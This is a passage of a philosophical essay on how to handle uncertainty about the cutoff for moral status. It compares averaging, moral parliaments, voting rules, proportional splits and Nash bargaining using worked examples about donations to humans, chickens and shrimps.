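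Bayesian models of this kind have had mixed success in predicting people's judgments. Xiang and colleagues found that the models predicted what people take a sentence to communicate better than they predicted when people judge it to be true. The models did worse on truth mainly because they predicted the distribution of thresholds inaccurately, and that distribution is the only part a theory of moral status would borrow. Xiang and colleagues suggest that adding conventions about thresholds from semantic theory might improve the models.

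A more basic problem is that the inferred threshold depends on what else is in the shop. Suppose the shop replaces most of its stock with short poles, so that the five lengths now make up 60, 20, 10, 7 and 3 per cent. The probability that a 3-metre pole counts as long rises from 0.44 to 0.81. This is sensible for "long". Qing and Franke (2014) designed a related model, based on the speaker's choice of words, to predict how people's judgments vary with the objects they see. But how much we owe a chicken can't depend on how many simpler animals exist. If "sentient enough for moral status" worked in the same way as "long", a farmer could raise the moral status of chickens by breeding billions of shrimp.

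### Whether usage or expert opinion can locate a moral cutoff

Someone looking for a better guide could use semantic theory to argue for putting a large share of the distribution just above zero. Xiang and colleagues distinguish adjectives like "long", whose threshold varies with context, from adjectives like "bent", which can apply to anything that has the property to any degree above zero. One sign of the difference is that "slightly bent" sounds natural, whereas "slightly long" is odd unless it means "slightly too long". "Slightly sentient" sounds more like "slightly bent", which would suggest that a being is sentient if it feels anything at all.

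However, this evidence concerns the word "sentient", not how much sentience is enough for moral status. In "too long to fit in the rack", another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, the size of the rack sets the threshold, and the usual length of poles is irrelevant. Likewise, what counts as "sentient enough for moral status" depends on what moral status requires, and we can't learn that from a study of adjectives. Schoenfield's worry about settling moral questions with survey data applies here too.

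Usage can still help in a more limited way, by showing which cases people treat as clear. A distribution that makes an adult human a borderline case is probably not about what people mean by moral status. People's judgments could also be evidence about the cutoff if there is a moral fact that they can detect, but nobody can independently check how well they detect it. Usage matters more if moral status is just a label for having enough sentience, because then the only thing left to settle is how people apply the label.

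A researcher could ask people who have thought hard about the subject instead of surveying everyone. She might ask each expert for the degrees of sentience at which they would be 5, 50 and 95 per cent confident that a being has moral status, fit a distribution to each set of answers, and combine the results. Suppose one expert spreads the cutoffs evenly from 0 to 0.2, another from 0.1 to 0.5, and a third from 0.4 to 0.8. A being with sentience of 0.3 then gets weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. Another common method is to multiply the distributions together, but it does not work here because the first and third experts have no cutoffs in common.

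The choice of experts also matters a lot. Adding two more people who agree with the first would raise the being's weight to 0.7. A researcher can check which weather forecasters have been right in the past and give them more influence. She can't do this for a moral cutoff, since no event will show that 0.2 was a better answer than 0.6. Expert elicitation is therefore more useful for estimating how much an animal feels, where later experiments might expose a bad estimate, than for deciding how much feeling is enough.

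Some evidence may still help people choose between standards. St. Jules suggests studying humans who have lost a function that other animals may lack, either permanently through brain damage or temporarily through drugs or magnetic brain stimulation. If people who can no longer tell a story about their own lives still find a burn terrible, that is a reason to give less weight to standards that require that ability. But damage to a function may also impair a patient's ability to report an experience, so the absence of a report wouldn't show that the suffering had stopped.

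## Combining the cutoffs by parliament, vote or bargain

A donor who has chosen a distribution over cutoffs still has to decide where her money goes. Suppose her distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, and a human has a capacity of 1, a chicken 0.4 and a shrimp 0.1. One unit of money can give the same benefit to 1 human, 10 chickens or 1,000 shrimps. The cutoffs then form three groups. Humans, chickens and shrimps all have moral status under cutoffs below 0.1, only humans and chickens have it under cutoffs between 0.1 and 0.4, and only humans have it under cutoffs above 0.4.

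| Cutoff | Share of cutoffs | Value of a unit spent on humans | Value of a unit spent on chickens | Value of a unit spent on shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 (all three count) | 10% | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 (humans and chickens count) | 30% | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 0.4 (only humans count) | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 4 | 100 |

If the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness, she gives everything to the shrimps, although they lack moral status on 90 per cent of the cutoffs. St. Jules suggested a moral parliament to avoid fanaticism. Several methods avoid it, and they have different implications for what she should do.

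### Why some philosophers reject averaging

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that averaging is fanatical, because unlikely views with enormous stakes can dominate it. A 10 per cent chance isn't very small, so someone could accept the result about shrimps without being a fanatic. But the same arithmetic applies to much smaller chances. If a unit of money could also help ten billion microscopic worms with a capacity of one millionth, the average value of helping them would be 10,000, a hundred times that of helping the shrimps. The donor would then spend everything on the worms, even though she is 99.9999 per cent sure that they don't matter.

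Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, formally define fanaticism and prove that averaging has the most extreme form of it. They illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian view, which values the left room at −1 and the right room at −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a duty-based view, which values them at −10,000 and −1,000. The averages are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though it has a credence of only 0.01 in the view that favors that room.

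MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism also arises under empirical uncertainty, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. One popular solution puts an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth to a person. But some moral views set no limit, because each additional being who fares well adds as much value as the one before. Someone who gives such a view any credence can't avoid the problem by limiting the other views. None of the donor's cutoffs sets a limit either, because on any cutoff that includes shrimps, the thousandth shrimp adds as much value as the first.

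Averaging also requires a common unit of value. The donor can use an adult human, who counts morally under all her cutoffs, as that unit, but people who combine different kinds of welfare may not have one.

A further objection is that averaging neglects compromises. Suppose ten units of money would pay for a clean-water project that helps 9 humans, 90 chickens and 9,000 shrimps. On every cutoff, this is at least 90 per cent as good as the best alternative. But its average value is only 94.5 per unit, so a donor who averages will still give everything to the shrimps. Newberry and Ord (2021) make the general point in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* with two theories, where the best option under each is barely conscionable under the other. An option that is fairly good under both seems more appropriate, but averaging selects it only for a narrow range of credences and exchange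 rates between the theories, and sometimes for none.

### Bostrom's parliament and its voting rule

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, sketched an alternative that he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person acts on the result. To stop a bare majority from having all the power, Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each decision, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

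A small party can therefore win on the issues it cares about most by giving way on others. Bostrom imagines someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism, the view that people should create as much happiness as possible. This person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on risks to human survival.

Newberry and Ord call the lottery "proportional chances voting". Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes between motions, propose new options and agree to back a compromise. Like Bostrom, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins (plurality voting). Members of a real legislature would soon notice the deception, but in an imaginary one we can stipulate that they don't.

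In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is unsure which animals count. She is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry, and would enjoy them in that order. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that vertebrates matter too but clams don't, 0.1 that all animals matter, and 0.2 in an absolute rule against eating pork. Her most probable theory favours the pie. The clams are the option most likely to be permissible, at 0.5. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would choose the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. They admit that the example doesn't contain enough detail to prove this.

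The donor's parliament might have 60 delegates who think only humans count, 30 who think chickens count too, and 10 who think all three count. If they can fund only one kind of being, no deal would leave every group better off than the lottery, so each delegate votes for her favourite and humans get all the money with 60 votes. If someone proposes the clean-water project, all 100 delegates support it. The humans-only delegates get 90 per cent of what they want for certain instead of a 60 per cent chance of all of it, and the others gain even more. The parliament is better than averaging at reaching this compromise, provided someone proposes it.

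### How a majority vote restores the sharp line

Suppose the delegates vote on the options two at a time, without bargaining. Humans beat chickens by 60 votes to 40 and beat shrimps by 90 to 10. The size of the benefits makes no difference, so humans would still win if a unit of money could help a million chickens instead of ten.

If chickens had a capacity of 0.49, they would have 49 per cent of the votes and get nothing, whereas at 0.51 they would have 51 per cent and get everything. The donor spread her cutoffs from 0 to 1 to avoid a sharp line, but in a choice between chickens and humans, her parliament gives the same result as a single view with a cutoff of 0.5.

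This happens whenever support for an option changes only once along the cutoffs. If every delegate with a cutoff up to some point x prefers chickens and every delegate above x prefers humans, the delegate with the median cutoff is always on the larger side, so the donor could ask only her. This is similar to the median voter theorem in political science. The same result holds in the parliaments of Bostrom and of Newberry and Ord when there are two options and nothing to trade, since they also choose the option with more votes. Only the distribution's median matters, so a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and one from 0.49 to 0.51 give the same line.

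Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives to averaging, but both still have a sharp cutoff. The first chooses the option with the highest median value, weighted by credence. They prove that this method isn't fanatical at all, but the median value of helping chickens jumps from 0 when their capacity is 0.49 to 10 when it is 0.51. The second uses a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values before averaging. If the donor leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of each option's values, helping humans scores 1, chickens 3.75 and shrimps 0, so chickens get the money. But if shrimps had a capacity of 0.11, helping them would score 12.5 and they would get the money instead. This trimming treats any chance of up to 10 per cent as zero, which is the abrupt rounding down of small probabilities that St. Jules wanted to smooth out.

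### Why the most probable cutoff is no guide

A simpler suggestion is to act on whichever moral theory seems most probable. Newberry and Ord object that the result depends on how finely a person divides the theories. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in egoism and 0.9 in utilitarianism should apparently act on utilitarianism. But if she divides that 0.9 equally among ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism, each has 0.09, and egoism becomes the most probable theory.

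A continuous distribution over cutoffs has no favourite, because every exact cutoff has a probability of zero. The donor could instead choose the cutoff with the highest probability density, but her uniform distribution has no peak, and changing the scale can create one anywhere. Measuring capacities by their square roots puts the peak at the top of the scale, where only humans count, and measuring them by their squares puts it near zero, where almost everything that feels counts. Neither change affects the probability that a chicken meets the cutoff.

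Grouping the cutoffs gives each group a positive probability, but the result then depends on how the donor divides them. Of the three groups in the table, the humans-only group is the largest. Suppose the donor also distinguishes cutoffs by whether they include dogs, at 0.6, and pigs, at 0.8. The humans-only group splits into three groups of 20 per cent each. The largest group is now the 30 per cent of cutoffs that include chickens but not shrimps, so the money goes to chickens, even though her choice affects no dogs or pigs. Choosing the option most likely to be best avoids this problem, because helping humans is best on 60 per cent of the cutoffs however she divides them. But this method still doesn't account for how much is at stake, and in a choice between two options it gives the same result as a majority vote.

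### Giving each view an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues defend variance voting for theories that have no common unit. As Baker explains it, the decision-maker rescales each theory's values for the available options so that every theory has the same variance (a measure of how spread out its values are), then averages the rescaled values, weighted by credence. The aim is to give theories with equal credence equal influence, even if one assigns much larger values than the other.

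For the donor, the standard deviation of the three values is about 0.47 if only humans count, 4.5 if chickens count too, and 469 if all three count. Dividing each value by the standard deviation for its cutoff and averaging gives scores of 1.34 for humans, 0.67 for chickens and 0.21 for shrimps, so the whole donation goes to humans. With only two options, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between them the same size on every view that isn't indifferent. Variance voting then becomes a majority vote, which again puts a sharp line at the median.

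Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result of variance voting. Suppose the donor could instead spend the money on harming ten humans, which has a value of −10 and is the worst option on every cutoff. Adding it changes the scores to 0.18 for humans, 0.43 for chickens and 0.23 for shrimps, so chickens now score highest. The bad option greatly increases the spread of values on the humans-only view, so rescaling shrinks the difference between helping one human and helping nobody. Newberry and Ord say that one drawback of such rescaling is that it can conflict with the principle that irrelevant alternatives shouldn't matter.

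Baker mainly objects that rescaling removes real differences in stakes. Suppose someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and in Dudeism, a half-serious religion that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, much more is at stake on Singer's view, so she should devote most of her resources to helping others. But variance voting gives Dudeism an equal say. The objection is especially strong for cutoffs, because the donor believes that a benefit to a human is worth the same on every cutoff, which gives her a common unit. Rescaling makes her calculate as if she lacked that unit.

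### Dividing the money instead of voting on it

Money is divisible, so a donor doesn't need to give it all to one charity. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes an investment banker who gives away most of her earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours helping future generations. Many people would tell her to split her donations 60/40. But if she follows her favourite theory or chooses the option most likely to be best, she gives everything to global health. Averaging the theories' values, weighted by her credences, usually has the same result. If each theory says that its preferred charity does five times as much good per dollar as the other, the average value of giving h per cent to global health is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when h is 100.

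Lloyd proposes dividing a person's resources among the theories in proportion to her credence in each, and treating each theory as the owner of its share. The owners can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. In the donor's case, this gives 60 per cent to humans, 30 per cent to chickens and 10 per cent to shrimps.

The appeal of splitting might be a bias. Lloyd notes that people whose pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while people offered four stock funds and one bond fund do the reverse. Neither group has a good reason to base the split on the number of funds. Lloyd argues that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about empirical risks, and that a rule can suit moral uncertainty even if it would be irrational for investments. The donor's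 60/30/10 split also differs from the savers' mistake, because it depends on how many cutoffs each animal meets, not on how many charities are available. But a reader who doesn't share Lloyd's intuition has little reason to accept the split.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explored a similar system of bargaining between owners. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, developed the idea and examined where a plain proportional split fails. Such a split cannot settle indivisible choices, such as whether to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and it can be disastrous when the owners' choices interact.

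They illustrate this with a flooded mine that has 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Partly blocking both kills every animal. The person deciding is torn between Singer's view that all these animals have the same status and Shelly Kagan's view that animals differ in status. In this example, Kagan's view makes a canary's life worth a quarter of a giraffe's.

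| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If the owners representing the two views each controlled half the bricks, all the animals would die, so Kaczmarek and colleagues let the owners negotiate. When a resource is divisible, the owners get a proportional split only if they can't agree on anything better. For an indivisible choice like this one, each owner holds a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in her view. Without a deal, a coin toss would decide which animals to save, with an expected value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft gives 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both owners agree to it.

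No such deal is available to the donor. If humans got less than 60 per cent, the humans-only owner would object. If humans got more, at least one of the other owners would lose more than she gained, since she values a unit spent on chickens ten times as much as one spent on humans. The owners therefore keep the 60/30/10 split. If the clean-water project were available, they would all prefer it to the split and pay for it together.

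When the owners of the lottery tickets can't agree, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either holding the lottery or choosing the option that would have been most likely to win it. If the lottery is held in the trolley case, someone with a credence of 0.1 in pushing the man has a 10 per cent chance of having to kill him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Under the second rule, that person wouldn't push the man, but the sharp line for indivisible gifts returns, because chickens would never win against humans at 0.49 but always would at 0.51.

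### Nash bargaining

Economists usually predict the outcome of a negotiation with a formula that John Nash published in 1950. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of all sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies a version in which credences act as bargaining power. If theory i has credence pᵢ and assigns value uᵢ to the agreement and dᵢ to the disagreement point, the solution maximises the product of the terms (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ.

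Suppose the donor gives fractions h, c and s of her money to humans, chickens and shrimps, and that no money goes to anyone if the talks fail. The gains are h if only humans count, h + 10c if chickens count too, and h + 10c + 1,000s if all three count. The product to maximise is

h^0.6 × (h + 10c)^0.3 × (h + 10c + 1,000s)^0.1.

The product is highest, at about 1.73, when roughly 67 per cent goes to humans, 24 per cent to chickens and 10 per cent to shrimps (these add up to 101 because of rounding). The 60/30/10 split gives 1.72, giving everything to humans gives 1, and giving everything to shrimps gives 0 because two of the three parties then gain nothing. Humans get more than their 60 per cent share because the other parties also value help for humans and so lose less by giving up part of their shares.

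Multiplying all the values on one view by a thousand multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change which division is best. This means the formula needs no common unit and largely avoids fanaticism. If a unit of money could help a billion shrimps instead of a thousand, the shrimps' share would rise only from 9.7 per cent to just under 10 per cent. People who find averaging fanatical will welcome this, but it may seem callous to those who think that helping a billion animals is more urgent than helping a thousand, though far more shrimps would benefit from the same share of the money.

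The result depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the negotiation fails, and an imaginary negotiation doesn't determine what that would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possibilities: each theory gets the worst available outcome by its own standards, a lottery lets one theory decide, or the person does nothing. If failed talks lead to the worst outcomes, the donor's division is the same to the nearest per cent. If they lead to a lottery, only the 60/30/10 split, or something equally good for every party, leaves no party worse off than the lottery would. The choice of disagreement point moves about 7 per cent of the money to or from humans.

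Attitudes to risk also affect the division, as Lloyd points out. If failed talks lead to the worst outcomes, and the value of the banker's donations to global health rises with the square root of the amount, global health gets 43 per cent instead of 60. Earlier dollars add more value than later ones, so the side backing global health is more willing to settle for a smaller share. Under Lloyd's property-rights approach, that side would keep its 60 per cent unless it chose to trade.

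In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging. In the published version of 2024, they were more favourable to bargaining and left open whether it is better than a form of averaging that uses the structure of each theory's values to set the exchange rate between theories.

### Testing the claim that one view could match the parliament

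St. Jules claimed that a single view could match the parliament's verdicts. St. Jules also claimed that, with cutoffs from 0 to 1, this view would ignore nothing important, give advice below every cutoff and never change suddenly. Whether these claims are true for moral status depends on the voting rule.

The claim about sudden changes is the easiest to check. The table shows how much of a divisible budget goes to humans as chickens' capacity rises from 0.49 to 0.51, when the only alternative is to help ten chickens with each unit.

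| Method | Humans' share, chickens at 0.49 | Humans' share, chickens at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote or variance voting between the two options | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional split | 51% | 49% |
| Nash bargaining, no money spent if talks fail | 57% | 54% |

The proportional split and Nash bargaining support St. Jules's claim, but voting does not. A real lottery also supports it, although the draw then produces a sudden change. A donor who averages over the cutoffs may also switch from one option to another, but only where the two have equal expected value. Under a majority vote, the donor switches when the share of cutoffs favouring chickens goes from 49 to 51 per cent, however much is at stake for the chickens.

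The claim that the view ignores nothing important also fails under majority voting. Chickens at 0.49 get nothing, even if there are billions of them and the alternative is a trivial benefit to one human. Under the proportional split and Nash bargaining, every being above zero gets something when there is money to divide, unless another use of the money is better according to the cutoffs that include that being. The share can still be tiny, since worms with a capacity of one millionth would control one dollar in every million.

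Almost every method provides some guidance about beings that most cutoffs exclude. If the donor can help either 1,000 shrimps or 900 shrimps at the same cost, 90 per cent of the delegates are indifferent and can abstain, and the rest will choose the larger number. The proportional account is less definite when she has to choose between chickens and shrimps. Kaczmarek and colleagues allow an indifferent owner to use her share either way. The humans-only owner's 60 per cent could therefore go to either animal, so it would be acceptable to give chickens anything from 30 to 90 per cent. A majority vote would give everything to chickens, by 30 votes to 10.

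A proportional split or a bargain therefore satisfies St. Jules's description best, at least for divisible resources. But the single moral view that would recommend a proportional split is strange. If each shrimp had a fixed moral weight and benefits simply added up, the donor should spend all her money wherever it did the most good. She could divide it 60/30/10 only if all three uses were equally good, and then any other division would be just as acceptable. If the same money could help ten times as many shrimps, a proportional donor would still give them 10 per cent, as though each shrimp had become less important. Averaging matches a more natural view, that a being's moral weight rises gradually with its capacity, and people can judge that view on its merits without imagining any delegates. The single view that matches a bargain is hard to explain except by describing the bargain.

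### The costs of a parliament

A parliament's decision depends on what is on its agenda, as the clean-water project shows, and sometimes on how the views are divided. Newberry and Ord avoid the second problem by letting delegates vote individually, so that ten versions of a theory with 9 delegates each have the same power as one theory with 90. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula also avoids it, because the exponents of identical theories add up. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula, which gives every party an exponent of one. They regard the difference as unimportant for their purposes, but it matters for cutoffs. Under Nash's formula, if two parties divide a gain that each values in proportion to its share, each gets half. If one party's view is counted twice because it covers two cutoffs with the same implications, its share rises to two thirds.

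Parliaments can also rank options inconsistently. Newberry and Ord consider three theories with equal credence whose rankings make option A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The same can happen with cutoffs. Suppose chickens have a capacity of two thirds and shrimps one third, so that a third of the cutoffs include only humans, a third include humans and chickens, and a third include all three. Each programme below helps a certain number of beings, all by the same amount.

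| Programme | Humans, chickens and shrimps helped | Value if only humans count | Value if humans and chickens count | Value if all three count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 2, 4, 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 1, 4, 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Each programme beats one of the other two by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The median result doesn't help, because support for A over B switches twice as the cutoff rises. The programme that comes last in a series of paired votes can win if someone arranges the earlier votes in its favour.

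Separate votes can even leave every delegate worse off. Suppose the same parliament votes on three proposals on different days. The first helps one human and harms four shrimps. The second helps one human and four shrimps but harms four chickens. The third helps four chickens and harms three humans. Each passes by two to one. Together, the proposals harm one more human than they help, while their effects on chickens and shrimps cancel out. Every delegate would therefore have preferred to reject all three.

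The delegates could avoid this by considering the proposals together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the general difficulty the problem of small worlds, which Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate with the case of Jenny. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, which gives much more weight to the donation, and in common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the killing. If she treats the decisions separately, bargaining leads to an even lottery on each. If she combines them, the bargain follows each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight, so she refuses to kill and gives the money to reducing extinction risk.

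Newberry and Ord observe that a single bargain over all the choices in a person's life would be consistent but far too complex to work out. They recommend convening the parliament for the sort of decision where it seems intuitively suitable. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose the more definite rule of including every plan the person can decide on now. Under this rule, Jenny should decide about the killing and the donation together, because she can. But nobody can settle a lifetime of dealings with animals at once, so later choices may still conflict with earlier ones. Newberry and Ord suggest that some problem of this kind is almost unavoidable, citing Nick Beckstead's argument that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, excessively timid or inconsistent across choices.

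For cutoffs on one scale, imagining a parliament is usually harder than calculating expected choiceworthiness, although Newberry and Ord suggest that it may be easier in practice. A donor who averages needs only the share of cutoffs that each animal meets and the size of each benefit. To work out a bargain, she also needs a list of every option the delegates might propose, a fallback, and the value of each option for every group of cutoffs. A policy affecting a thousand species with different capacities could divide the cutoffs into a thousand groups, each with its own delegates to satisfy.

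## Testing whether an arbitrary distribution improves on an arbitrary line

A theorist who can't explain why moral status should begin at being 412 rather than being 413 can avoid the question by using a probability distribution over cutoffs. But she then has to explain why being 412 gets a weight of 0.412 rather than 0.35, and likewise for every other being in the row. A critic can say that she has replaced an unjustified number with an unjustified curve. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* counts a distribution as arbitrary if its scale, range or shape lacks sufficient justification.

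St. Jules has made this kind of objection himself. In its post on rounding down small probabilities, Rethink Priorities used an external standard to decide when to round, but conceded that when the standard applies is still somewhat arbitrary. St. Jules replied that this seemed to move the problem elsewhere, since the standard might need a further standard to justify it. He added that any theory with a precise threshold will eventually depend on an arbitrary-looking intuition about some number. The post's author accepted that rules about when to round will probably be vague and depend on the context.

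Contrary to the objection, a theorist with a single cutoff also has to choose a distribution, because a single cutoff is a distribution with all of its weight at one point. Someone who draws the line at being 412 gives no weight to cutoffs at being 411 or being 413, which is harder to defend than giving all three about the same weight. Since neither theorist can fully justify their choice of distribution, it is more useful to compare how much damage a bad choice can do in each case.

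### The borderline region and the stakes

Floris and Timmer's objection to the boundaries of a vague region also applies to a distribution with a limited range. They stress that a boundary affects which beings have moral status, not just how people treat the doubtful cases. Suppose the cutoffs are uniform from 0.3 to 0.7. Being 300 then has a weight of 0 and being 301 has a weight of 0.0025. But every step inside the region also adds 0.0025, so the change at the boundary is no bigger than the others. This makes the objection much weaker for decisions about one being. It is stronger for large populations, because a billion beings at 0.301 would count as much as 2.5 million humans, while a billion at 0.3 would count for nothing. A bell curve has no boundary, but its results for very large populations depend on the exact thickness of its tail.

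A distribution partly answers the objection about high stakes, because it divides one large difference into many small ones, but the choice of distribution can still have high stakes. Being 400 has a weight of 0.25 if the cutoffs run from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 if they run from 0 to 1. For a farm with a million such animals, the difference equals the moral weight of 150,000 humans.

Floris and Timmer accept caution as a response to a threshold that is merely vague, but they hold that if the threshold is arbitrary, the theory of moral status itself has to change. A distribution that only guides decisions doesn't meet their objection, because under the unchanged theory, status still begins suddenly at some point. A theorist could meet it by adopting the averaged weights as her moral view, but that would mean giving up the threshold.

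### How far an unjustified choice can move the result

A theorist may have no reason to centre her view on 0.5 rather than 0.6. If she uses a single cutoff, moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 removes all the moral weight of the hundred beings from 500 to 599. If she uses a uniform distribution, moving it from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.8 removes some weight from almost every being between 300 and 800, but never more than 0.25. Both changes remove the same total weight across the row, equivalent to 100 humans. The totals match because both changes raise the average cutoff by 0.1, and the area between two cumulative curves that don't cross equals the difference between their average cutoffs.

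Spreading the cutoffs therefore divides the effect of an arbitrary shift among more beings without reducing the total. This makes no difference to a policy that affects everyone in the row equally, but it matters a lot to a decision about one species, which could gain or lose its entire weight if there were only one cutoff and it moved.

How much averaging over cutoffs reduces the effect of an arbitrary choice of position depends on the width of the distribution. Shifting a distribution changes any being's weight by at most the size of the shift multiplied by the highest density. If the distribution is uniform from 0.3 to 0.7, its density is 2.5, so a shift of 0.02 changes a weight by at most 0.05. If it is uniform from 0.49 to 0.51, its density is 50, and the same shift can take a being from no weight to full weight. People who think vagueness is harmless usually want the borderline region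 to be as small as possible, to leave fewer doubtful cases, but with averaging, a smaller region makes its exact position more important.

An arbitrary choice of distribution can also reverse a decision. Suppose rescuing being 400 would mean giving up a benefit to a human that is 0.35 times as large. On a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, the being has a weight of 0.4, so the rescue is better. On a bell curve with a centre of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its weight is 0.31, so the rescue is worse. The decision depends on a shape that nobody can justify, but someone who acts on the wrong distribution loses only 0.04 by rescuing the being or 0.05 by leaving it. If she instead chose the wrong one of two single cutoffs, at 0.39 and 0.41, she would lose 0.35 by rescuing it or 0.65 by leaving it. In general, when two distributions support different decisions about one being, someone who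 acts on the wrong one loses less than the difference between the two weights.

That difference is small when the dispute is about the centre or general shape of a wide distribution, and in that case a distribution clearly improves on a line. The difference can be huge when the dispute is about scale. A chicken's weight is 0.0026 if the cutoffs are spread evenly over the number of neurons and 0.69 if they are spread evenly over its logarithm, and choosing the wrong scale is nearly as bad as misplacing a single cutoff. The improvement also depends on averaging over the cutoffs, because a majority vote among them produces a sharp line at the median.

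### Distributions over distributions

If nothing makes one exact cutoff correct, then probably nothing makes 0.3 to 0.7 the exact range of borderline cases either. Someone who handles a vague cutoff by spreading weight over candidate cutoffs might handle this higher-order vagueness the same way.

Suppose she gives equal weight to a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 and another from 0.1 to 0.9. Being 400 has a weight of 0.25 on the narrow distribution and 0.375 on the wide one, which average 0.3125. Being 200 has weights of 0 and 0.125, which average 0.0625. Doing this for every being gives a new cumulative curve that runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and is steepest in the middle. This curve is just as exact as the two she started with.

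She might then doubt whether the two ranges deserve equal weight. If the narrow one gets a weight of q, the combined curve is

F(c) = q × F₁(c) + (1 − q) × F₂(c),

where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative shares for the narrow and wide ranges. Suppose she thinks q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The average of q is still 0.5, so the curve doesn't change at all. If she thinks q is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the average is 0.6 and being 400 gets 0.3. Every further layer of doubt affects the result only by changing the average value of q. However many layers she adds, she ends up with one exact distribution, and a critic can ask why being 400 has a weight of 0.3125 and not 0.3126. A parliament has the same problem, because delegates with the same cutoff want the same things regardless of which range they came from.

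St. Jules suggests that people could stop adding layers when the result no longer affects a decision, and that the results might sometimes converge. In the example, the second layer moved being 400's weight from 0.25 to 0.3125, a change of 0.0625. If each later layer moved it at most half as far as the one before, all later layers combined could move it by at most another 0.0625. But the changes might not shrink this way. Even a stable result would depend on the starting point. Someone who began with ranges of 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 1 would give being 400 an average weight of 0.125, and that number might be just as stable as more layers were added.

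A more modest response is to treat the exact curve as a rough model of a vague attitude, much as a surveyor can draw the edge of a hill as a thin line without believing that the hill ends at an exact point. The theorist then doesn't have to defend 0.3125 against 0.3126, but she has to avoid conclusions that depend on the difference.

### Whether other arbitrary numbers excuse this one

St. Jules's reply that arbitrary numbers are hard to avoid anywhere in ethics is somewhat persuasive. Anyone who compares an hour of mild headache with five minutes of severe toothache, or a pleasure with an unfulfilled desire, needs an exact exchange rate to settle every case, and no rate seems uniquely correct. If an unjustified number were enough to discredit a moral theory, we would have to reject nearly every theory that weighs one interest against another.

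The reply works against a critic who accepts such trade-offs and rejects the distribution only because its numbers look arbitrary, but it doesn't support any particular distribution. It works equally well for someone who puts the cutoff at being 412, because she can say that her number is no more arbitrary than the exchange rate between headaches and toothaches. The reply therefore can't show that a distribution is better than a line. The distribution's advantage is that its arbitrary numbers usually do less damage.

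Trade-offs between pains are also easier to check than cutoffs. A person who has had both a headache and a toothache can compare them from experience, and if many people would accept ten minutes of one to avoid one minute of the other, a theorist has some reason to use a rate near ten. Memories of pain are unreliable, but the comparison still narrows the options. Nobody can compare being 300 with being 500 in this way and discover that moral status began between them.

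The arbitrary numbers also accumulate. A theory that uses a distribution over cutoffs still needs exchange rates between pains, pleasures and desires. If an animal's weight could reasonably be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, and the badness of its pain anywhere from 1 to 3 units, the product could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2, a sixfold range.

### Grilo and St. Jules on exact probabilities

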